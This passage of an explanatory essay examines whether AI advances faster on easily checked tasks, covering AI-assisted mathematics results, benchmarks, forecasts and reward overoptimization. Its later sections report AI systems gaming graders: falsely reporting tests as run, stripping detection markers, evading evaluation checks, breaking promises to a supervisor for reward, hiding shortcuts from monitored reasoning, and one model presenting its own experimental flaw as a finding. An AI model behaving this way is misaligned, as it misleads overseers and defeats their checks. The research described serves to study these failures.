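People also had a large influence on the results, as in an experiment on *Nikodym sets*. A set is a Nikodym set if every point in the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and the aim is to make the set as small as possible. In a plane of q² points, where q is the square of a prime number, AlphaEvolve's first sets left out only about q log q points. The researchers then told it, without suggesting a method, that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, and it soon found sets that did so. For q = 10,201, that is roughly eleven times as many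 points, ignoring constant factors. On a truly open problem, nobody can tell the system that a better answer exists, which is one reason to expect matching a record to be easier than setting one.

AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. Setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average, but finding the right goal can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

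The form of the score also mattered. For a puzzle about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than counting contacts, because it also rewarded near misses. This supports Wei's condition that rewards should be continuous. Some programs exploited loopholes in the scoring, for example when the evaluator checked only selected points to confirm that a function was positive.

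Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were within reach but that nobody had spent the time to find. They doubt that it is the right tool for problems that need a deep new idea. According to Quanta Magazine, Gómez-Serrano thought that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The system's advantage was that it could work on dozens of problems in different fields without an expert in each.

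A record-breaking construction also shows only that the old record could be beaten. Showing that no better construction exists requires a proof, which a program that counts points cannot evaluate.

### Proof checkers as verifiers

Lean is a programming language for formal proofs. It treats a statement as a type, which describes a kind of data, and a proof as a program that produces data of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean's kernel checks that every part of the program has the right type, and rejects the proof if any part doesn't. The kernel could contain a bug, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, which are unlikely to share the same bug.

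A proof checker lets a system produce its own training examples. In 2022 OpenAI trained a language model to write Lean proofs and added each new proof to the training data, which let the model prove harder statements, as *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems* describes. DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning. Too few problems existed in Lean, so DeepMind trained another network to translate about a million from ordinary language. Many translations were inaccurate but still useful for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, and Lean can check a proof of it.

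At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. According to ZME Science's *DeepMind AI Matches Top Students in Solving Math Olympiad Problems*, AlphaProof took three days on its three problems, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

A year later, AlphaProof could still formalise only fairly simple research proofs. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find a construction in three dimensions, a reasoning system called Deep Think to prove that it worked, and AlphaProof to translate the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof involved elliptic curves, which were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand. By September 2026 language models could formalise much harder proofs, including the fluid flow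 proof described below.

### Two conjectures disproved

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, as n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, the model's proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The proof relies on algebraic number theory, which few people had expected to be relevant.

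OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not an AlphaEvolve-style search. OpenAI gave the model a collection of Erdős problems, without training it specifically for mathematics or giving it a scaffold to search through proof strategies. According to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the model produced the mathematics in a single attempt, and people then worked with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the presentation. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and Alon, Bloom and their seven co-authors also simplified and generalised it. The model had apparently learned enough about sound reasoning to produce a correct proof without an evaluator like the one FunSearch needed to discard thousands of bad programs.

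The counterexample that disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July was much easier to check. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point to another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first. Mathematicians can confirm a counterexample by computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found one with the company's model Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. It shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it was extremely quick to verify but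 that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

### Navier–Stokes and the October release

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for determining whether a smooth flow can break down under these equations, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a flow can break down in this way, because a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unbounded speed in a finite time.

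About 10,000 agents found the proof some 88 hours after the first ones started, and another model took 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the cost was in the millions of dollars. Staff made several decisions along the way:

- They started the project after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems.
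- They assigned different groups of agents to prove and to disprove the statement.
- When agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved others from the remaining Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes.
- They used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

The rumours concerned work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a different version of the problem without viscosity. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before publication. The rumours may still have influenced the choice of problem, much as the hint about Nikodym sets indicated to AlphaEvolve that a better answer existed.

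In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all came from one agent responding to one prompt, and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. One result lowered the exponent for multiplying large matrices from about 2.37 to 2.25, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, though the method is not yet practical. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, and that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, which leaves human readers to check the rest.

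### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeros determine how prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis. The attempt raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

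Alpöge began concentrated work on the problem with Claude on 6 October and made the decisive advance on 15 November, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). On 20 November he released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page note. He says in the note that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, some of which he did not yet fully understand, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

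The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof the next day. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) describes the checks. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two comparison tools confirmed that the theorem matched the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, which rules out a proof of an easier statement. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. Independent checkers also accepted the proof, one in just over three minutes. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

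This is strong evidence for both mastery and speed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof. It also reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. If the draft is correct, a person also found a proof without AI, though mathematicians are still checking it and this is taking far longer.

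### Better models or better checking?

Mathematical proofs were as easy to check in 2025 as in 2026, so checkability cannot by itself explain the timing of these results. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, argues that new abilities in mathematics and other fields emerge as models become better at prediction in general. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began once it upgraded to a model with a pretraining loss of about 0.76, measured on OpenAI's own code.

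The comparison is informative because the kind of test stayed the same while the models changed. But it is not a controlled experiment, because newer models may also have had more reinforcement learning or more time to work on each problem. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its pretraining loss. To isolate the effect of pretraining loss, researchers could give base models with different losses the same reinforcement learning and the same amount of time on the same problems.

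The AlphaEvolve experiments provide some independent support. On an easy problem, the cheapest way to beat the record was to run a small language model many times, which cost a few dollars. On the harder Nikodym problem, the small model never found the most elaborate constructions. As with RLVR, an evaluator can select good ideas only if the model sometimes produces them. General ability therefore seems to matter more where success is rare at the start, even when checking is perfect.

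### Missing failures and borrowed questions

Companies announce solved problems more readily than failed attempts. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent money on without solving.

The October release was more informative because OpenAI disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 groups answers about one of them, the model made publishable progress on roughly 9%. OpenAI chose the problems, so this rate may not hold for open problems in general. OpenAI also did not release the prompts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, which quotes Sutherland's advice to treat claims about single prompts as unverified until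 others can replicate them. Without the prompts, others can't tell how much help the model had, though they can still check the proofs. A fixed list of unsolved problems would give a fairer success rate. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes such a benchmark, in which programs check the proposed solutions.

People also posed all the problems above. Erdős alone left thousands of questions, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* says that AI's greatest mathematical successes up to mid-2026 were on these. A well-posed conjecture already has a clear objective, because somebody has chosen the concepts and stated exactly what would settle the question. To practise posing questions, a system would need a score for how worthwhile a question is, which a proof checker cannot provide.

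## Whether AI advances faster on tasks that are easy to check

Results in board games, contest mathematics and formal proofs are all easy to check, so AI's success in these areas cannot by itself show that easy checking sped up progress. AI might have advanced just as fast if the results were harder to check. To find out, researchers have to compare progress on tasks that are easy to check with progress on tasks that are not.

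### A census of improvement loops

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, made one such comparison by counting published improvement loops, in which an AI system uses its own failures to get better. They found 55 loops across 22 domains, which include genomics, law and philosophy. They then placed each domain on a five-step ladder, according to how a benchmark of practical work in that domain checks an attempt:

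1. A program runs tests or compares the answer with a key.
2. A simulation shows what the answer would lead to.
3. The work has to reproduce a result that somebody has already reported.
4. Somebody carries out the proposed procedure with an instrument, as in a laboratory.
5. Experts mark the work against a rubric, because there is no correct answer to compare it with.

Of the 55 loops, 53 were on the first three steps. A loop in robotic manipulation was on the fourth, and a loop in law that classified criminal charges was on the fifth. Eight domains had no loops. The census contained 22 loops until August 2026, when Tan and colleagues added 33, all on the first two steps.

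Domains that are harder to check tended to have fewer loops. The rank correlation between a domain's step and its number of loops was −0.75, where 1 means the two orderings match, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and values close to 0 mean they are unrelated. A correlation this strong would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

Loops may be rare in some domains because models are bad at the subject. Tan and colleagues had scores on exam-style questions for 17 of the domains, and these correlated with the number of loops at 0.64. To separate the influence of the verifier from that of exam scores, they calculated partial correlations, which relate two variables after removing what a third predicts about each. With exam scores held constant, the correlation between the verifier's step and the number of loops was −0.67. With the step held constant, the correlation between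 exam scores and the number of loops was 0.45, which was not statistically significant.

Models scored between 67.8 and 80.8 in economics, clinical decision support, law, history and philosophy, about as well as in domains where loops have worked. Yet these five domains had only one loop among them, in law. Robotic manipulation had a loop even though models scored 12.8 there.

Seventeen domains are too few to show that verifiers matter more than capability. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.26 to −0.88 for the verifier and from −0.06 to 0.77 for capability, so the two could easily be equally strong. Exam scores are also a poor measure of capability. On six pairs of benchmarks, models scored 35 to 83 points lower on practical work than on recall. If exam scores miss much of what makes a model capable, some of capability's influence may be wrongly attributed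 to the verifier.

Tan and colleagues also assigned the steps themselves, while presenting their own self-improvement system, MetaRSI-v1, as a way to extend such loops to new domains. They published a reason for each assignment, but the test would be fairer if other people assigned the steps without knowing how many loops each domain had.

The larger problem is that the census counts publications instead of measuring performance. This makes it good evidence of where researchers build loops but weak evidence of where AI improves fastest. An automated loop needs an automated score, so almost by definition, few loops exist where only experts can judge the work. The exam scores in history and philosophy also show that models can learn a good deal about a subject without any loop in it.

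The survey by Chen and colleagues addresses the question more directly because it covers how well the loops worked. They found that self-improvement was strongest where verification was strongest. Their survey also suggests that convenience was not the only reason researchers chose checkable tasks. Early systems asked a model to correct its own reasoning without outside feedback, which often failed and sometimes made the answers worse. Nearly all the newer systems for revising answers rely on an outside signal, such as the result of running a program.

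The survey is limited because its sample favours recent papers, 74% of them from 2026, and because only one person classified them. It includes companies' internal work only if they published it. The survey and the census also draw on much of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent findings would be.

### Testing for acceleration

Another approach is to ask where progress has sped up. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, tested for acceleration in four measures in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Its researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a finite date, and checked which best predicted the next six months of results.

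Three of the measures had accelerated: an index that combines many benchmarks, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the length of software tasks that models can complete. The best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, at about the same time as developers started using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer, so the curves cannot show which of these changes mattered.

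The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It tests whether models can write machine-learning programs for unusual problems, with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not aimed their recent training at this kind of setting. It also warns that only about a year of the data predates reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

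Epoch AI cautions that the three measures showing acceleration focus on programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check answers, and that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. But WeirdML V2 can't represent those other tasks, because a program scores it too. If it differs from the other measures, the reason is more likely to be what companies train their models to do than how easily the answers can be checked.

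Results also differ between mathematics and software engineering, though both are easy to check. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index. On the software index, it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The differences are small, but checkability cannot explain why the models rank differently on the two indexes.

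### How far and how fast in each domain

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress across domains by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human professional takes on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that time horizons on software and research tasks had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

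METR found that time horizons grew at similar exponential rates in other domains, but from very different levels. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR therefore expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In preliminary results from 2025, the horizon for operating a computer through its screen was about one-hundredth as long as those for software, contest mathematics or science questions. If the computer-use horizon doubled every seven months, it would need almost seven doublings, or nearly four years, to match the software horizon in those results.

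Difficulty in checking probably doesn't explain this gap, because a program can often inspect the computer afterwards to tell whether someone has renamed a file or changed a setting. The contest and science benchmarks also have answer keys, so METR's comparison covers many subjects but few tasks that are hard to check.

Freelance work is a better example of such a task. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 paid projects in areas such as architecture, animation and graphic design. Human evaluators decide whether an AI agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months. The evaluators also tried using AI judges, which scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make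 an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model had flaws that a judge could notice only by opening the model in the right software.

Scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems with checkable answers, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). That is a gain of 54 percentage points, compared with about 14 for freelance work. Percentage points understate progress near zero, so it's fairer to compare the odds of success. The odds rose about 24-fold in mathematics and 7.5-fold in freelance work, so mathematics still improved more, but by a smaller margin. This comparison is also rough, because scores climb faster on a benchmark whose problems are all about equally hard.

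Forecasts of world events can be scored clearly, but only after the events happen, so they fail Wei's condition that checking should take seconds. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs with ten professional forecasters, where a score of zero means that the two sides did equally well. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −0.26 in summer 2026, and chance could easily explain the summer 2026 difference. The four best individual forecasters were still human. Slow checking did not prevent a large gain in about a year, though developers may make up for some of the delay by practising on questions about the past.

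A general-purpose model can improve quickly at a task with clear rules and still be far from the best at it. One example is Slay the Spire, a strategy video game with exact rules and a clear way to win. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best language models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20% of runs, while top human players win an estimated 85%. These were general-purpose models that had to click through the game's screens, so the result does not show how well a program trained by self-play could do.

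### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI also tested models on tasks its staff do, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports, analysing AI data centres and planning experiments. In the first round, in October 2026, six models each had one attempt at 11 tasks, with about as much background information as a new employee would get.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the criteria on average, which was not enough for Epoch to accept any of the work without revision. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A program could easily have counted the missing answers,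 but somebody had to realise that the experiment was flawed.

The second round, in November, had much the same outcome. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

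The 17-point difference suggests that conventional benchmarks don't measure something that matters in this kind of work. The best average also rose from 65% to 82% in about a month. If the two rounds were equally difficult, progress on hard-to-check work was fast, even though the models still failed. But eleven tasks at one organisation are too few to measure a trend, and the staff who marked them knew what they wanted from an employee.

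Other hard-to-check skills have been measured even less. In *AI #196*, from November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz still judged AI to be remarkably bad at writing. One critic's opinion is little evidence of how fast AI's writing is improving, but few people have tried to measure this in a way that others would accept.

### Data, money and missing benchmarks

Models are clearly better at many checkable tasks, but checkability may not be the cause. Programmers have published vast amounts of code, often with tests and a history of corrections. Historians and philosophers have also published a great deal, but they seldom record their failed drafts and abandoned arguments. A model may learn programming more easily because its training data shows more of how the work gets done.

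AI may also advance faster on some tasks because developers invest more in them. In AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview, METR researcher David Rein says that METR focuses on software because it matters for the risks METR studies, AI developers concentrate on it, and its results are easier to check. He accepts that this focus could make AI look more capable than it is at tasks developers have neglected. If the developers' methods are general, though, developers might extend them to other tasks fairly easily once they have a commercial reason to.

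The effects of investment and checkability are hard to separate because checkability can attract investment. A company may spend heavily on AI for programming because tests make training work well there, which makes the spending part of how checkability speeds up progress. But if the company spends because customers pay well for software, the investment is a rival explanation. Comparing two equally profitable kinds of work, only one of which is easy to check, would help distinguish these cases.

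Benchmarks often include only work that is easy to grade, as Hong and colleagues point out. The same bias weakens the evidence for Wei's law. If there is no recorded progress at giving good advice, models may not have improved, or nobody may have measured whether they have. Developers also train models on tasks that resemble popular benchmarks, which can raise scores more than useful ability.

Controlled experiments avoid most of these problems. When Pu and colleagues removed the filter that checked a model's self-written problems, accuracy collapsed, although the model and the task stayed the same. This is better evidence that checking matters during training than any comparison between domains, but the experiment tested small models predicting the output of short programs. To test the effect on a whole field, researchers could track progress in a domain before and after somebody builds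 a verifier that makes its tasks easy to check, and compare it with a similar domain that still has none.

### What forecasters expected

If checkability speeds up progress more than people realise, forecasts should have underestimated progress mainly on checkable tasks. Early forecasts about games erred in both directions. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no program beat the champion in a match until 1997. That year the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that Go might take another hundred years. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed that it would take ten more. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

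Forecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress more consistently in mathematics. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on other subjects, gave 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

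The writer Benjamin Todd scored more recent forecasts, including his own, against what happened:

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
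| First solution to an open problem such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None by late 2026 (most forecasters) | None |

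The largest forecasting errors were on checkable tasks. Progress on FrontierMath was more than three years ahead of Todd's forecast, even though he had been more optimistic than most. Revenue was only about five months ahead of the superforecasters' figure, and the forecasts for GDP and jobs were right. Leaders of AI companies, however, were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

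The table is only weak evidence that people underestimated AI mainly where its work is easy to check, because the last three rows measure how much people use AI and pay for it, not how well it does a task that is hard to check. Companies take time to adopt a new tool, so a model could have become an excellent legal adviser without much immediate effect on GDP. A proper test would need old forecasts of how well AI would write a novel or advise a client, but these are scarce, partly because nobody could agree on how to score them.

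Todd's explanation of his errors also has little to do with checkability. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he did not know whether that would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly a benchmark score can climb once it leaves zero, since going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Both mistakes would lead him to predict too little progress on any kind of task, but they would be especially easy to see in percentage scores on checkable benchmarks.

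Being easy to check may have mattered more for Todd's forecast about famous open problems. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas, but in mathematics, where a proof checker can judge both, the gap turned out to be small. History and law still have no such checker for the comparable step, from passing an exam to producing a new interpretation that experts accept, and the forecasts Todd scored don't cover it.

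## When the score and the goal come apart

A system trained against an automatic checker gets better at whatever the checker measures. If that differs from what people want, further training can make the results worse. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart described it in the 1970s in connection with monetary policy.

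### A small example

Suppose a language model writes answers to a question and an automated judge scores them out of 100. The true quality of ordinary answers is spread evenly between 0 and 90, and the judge scores these perfectly. But one answer in 1,000 contains an impressive invented quotation. The judge gives it 100, although its true quality is only 10. The developer collects n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, the results are:

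| Answers to choose from | Score of the chosen answer | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 |
| 10 | 82 | 81 |
| 100 | 90 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 39 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 |

The judge is right about 99.9% of answers in every row. An invented quotation appears 1% of the time when there are ten answers to choose from and 63% of the time when there are 1,000, and it wins whenever it appears. A developer who saw only the scores would think the answers were still improving.

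Random errors do less damage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. If both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the score is a gain in true quality, so true quality rises more slowly than the score but does not fall. True quality can fall only if the errors are concentrated among the answers with the highest scores, as they are in the table.

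### How true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Developers often train these models with a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Checking the results against real preferences would have taken many human judgements, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its gold score.

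They optimised in two ways, by keeping the best of n answers and by reinforcement learning. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model. The gold score R closely followed these curves:

- best of n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly the true score rises at first, and β how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. When d reaches 5, no gain is left. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

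Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons to train them on raised the true score. A penalty for moving away from the original model had only the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, so removing that model does not prevent overoptimization.

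Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread in the quality of answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once the data are the limit, doubling the gain means quadrupling the logarithm. Ignoring the constants, that means going from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fitted a law of this form well.

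This counts against the speed claim for tasks whose goal exists only in people's judgements, because more computing power cannot make up for missing judgements. But the bound applies only when researchers choose the pairs to compare without knowing anything about the answers' quality, so it does not cover developers who keep collecting comparisons of their improved model's answers.

### Cases from self-improving systems

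Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, from around 1980, searched for new concepts using heuristics (rules of thumb) that it could also modify. Each heuristic had a "worth" score that rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery. Lenat found that one heuristic had reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the credits for other heuristics' discoveries. This kind of error is especially harmful to recursive improvement, because a program that relies on false credit will use the wrong heuristics to find its next improvements.

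The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that modifies itself, produced a similar case in 2025. Some versions reported running tests they had not run. Its developers, Jenny Zhang and colleagues, detected this using special markers in the records of real tool use, and scored new versions on avoiding false reports. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, without stopping the false reports.

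Also in 2025, Sakana AI announced that an automated system had made routines for graphics chips 10 to 100 times faster. Users soon found that some of the speed-ups were false, and one user measured a routine that ran about three times slower than the original. A flaw in the evaluation code had let some routines avoid the check on their answers. The largest speed-ups in an automated search deserve the most suspicion, just as every score over 90 in the example above belongs to a bad answer.

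In all three cases, people looked closely at unusually good results. A program that gained 5% in the same way would have been harder to catch, so the known cases probably understate how often this happens.

### Models that learn to please the grader

Some forms of reward hacking exploit a flaw in one particular test. A more general strategy is to work out what the grader rewards, which can raise the score on many tasks. This is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows its developers, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

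In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the score from the goal by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; the other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

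The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The models also increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers across 14 coding evaluations. None of these versions had received safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

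vigji (2026) tried to repeat the finding on an open model in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, comparing versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR, but did not find the effect. Differences in model size, amount of training or grader quality could explain this. But *why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro, like o3, behaves differently depending on its beliefs about the grader: its attempts to game tasks depend on how capable it believes the grader is and whether it believes partial success earns points.

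One explanation treats training as a form of selection. Suppose a model tries to guess the grader's preferences in 20% of its attempts, and these attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. If training copies only the successful attempts, the share that involves guessing rises from 20% to about 27% (0.12 / 0.44). Biologists describe this kind of change with the Price equation, which relates the spread of a trait to its correlation with reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that the equation closely matched simulated training with GRPO. Traits correlated with reward became more common, but a trait that no attempt displayed could not spread.

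Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a broader framework of this kind. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose training consists of 10,000 updates spread evenly over 100 environments. A trick that works in one environment can gain from only 100 updates, while guessing what the grader will reward can gain from all 10,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model.

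Varied training does not by itself favour reward-seeking over honest work, because doing what the developers want also works on every task if the graders are accurate. Reward-seeking has an advantage where graders make mistakes, and more varied training probably means developers have more graders to get right.

The habit of cheating may also stay within graded tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments they could find. It cheated often on other graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary model on ungraded ones. But it helped with harmful requests when a prompt told it that it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible. This is reassuring about everyday use, but less so about self-improvement, where nearly every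 task has a score.

### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

Developers can catch some reward hacking by reading a model's written reasoning. But penalising the model for writing about shortcuts can teach it to leave them out of its reasoning while still taking them.

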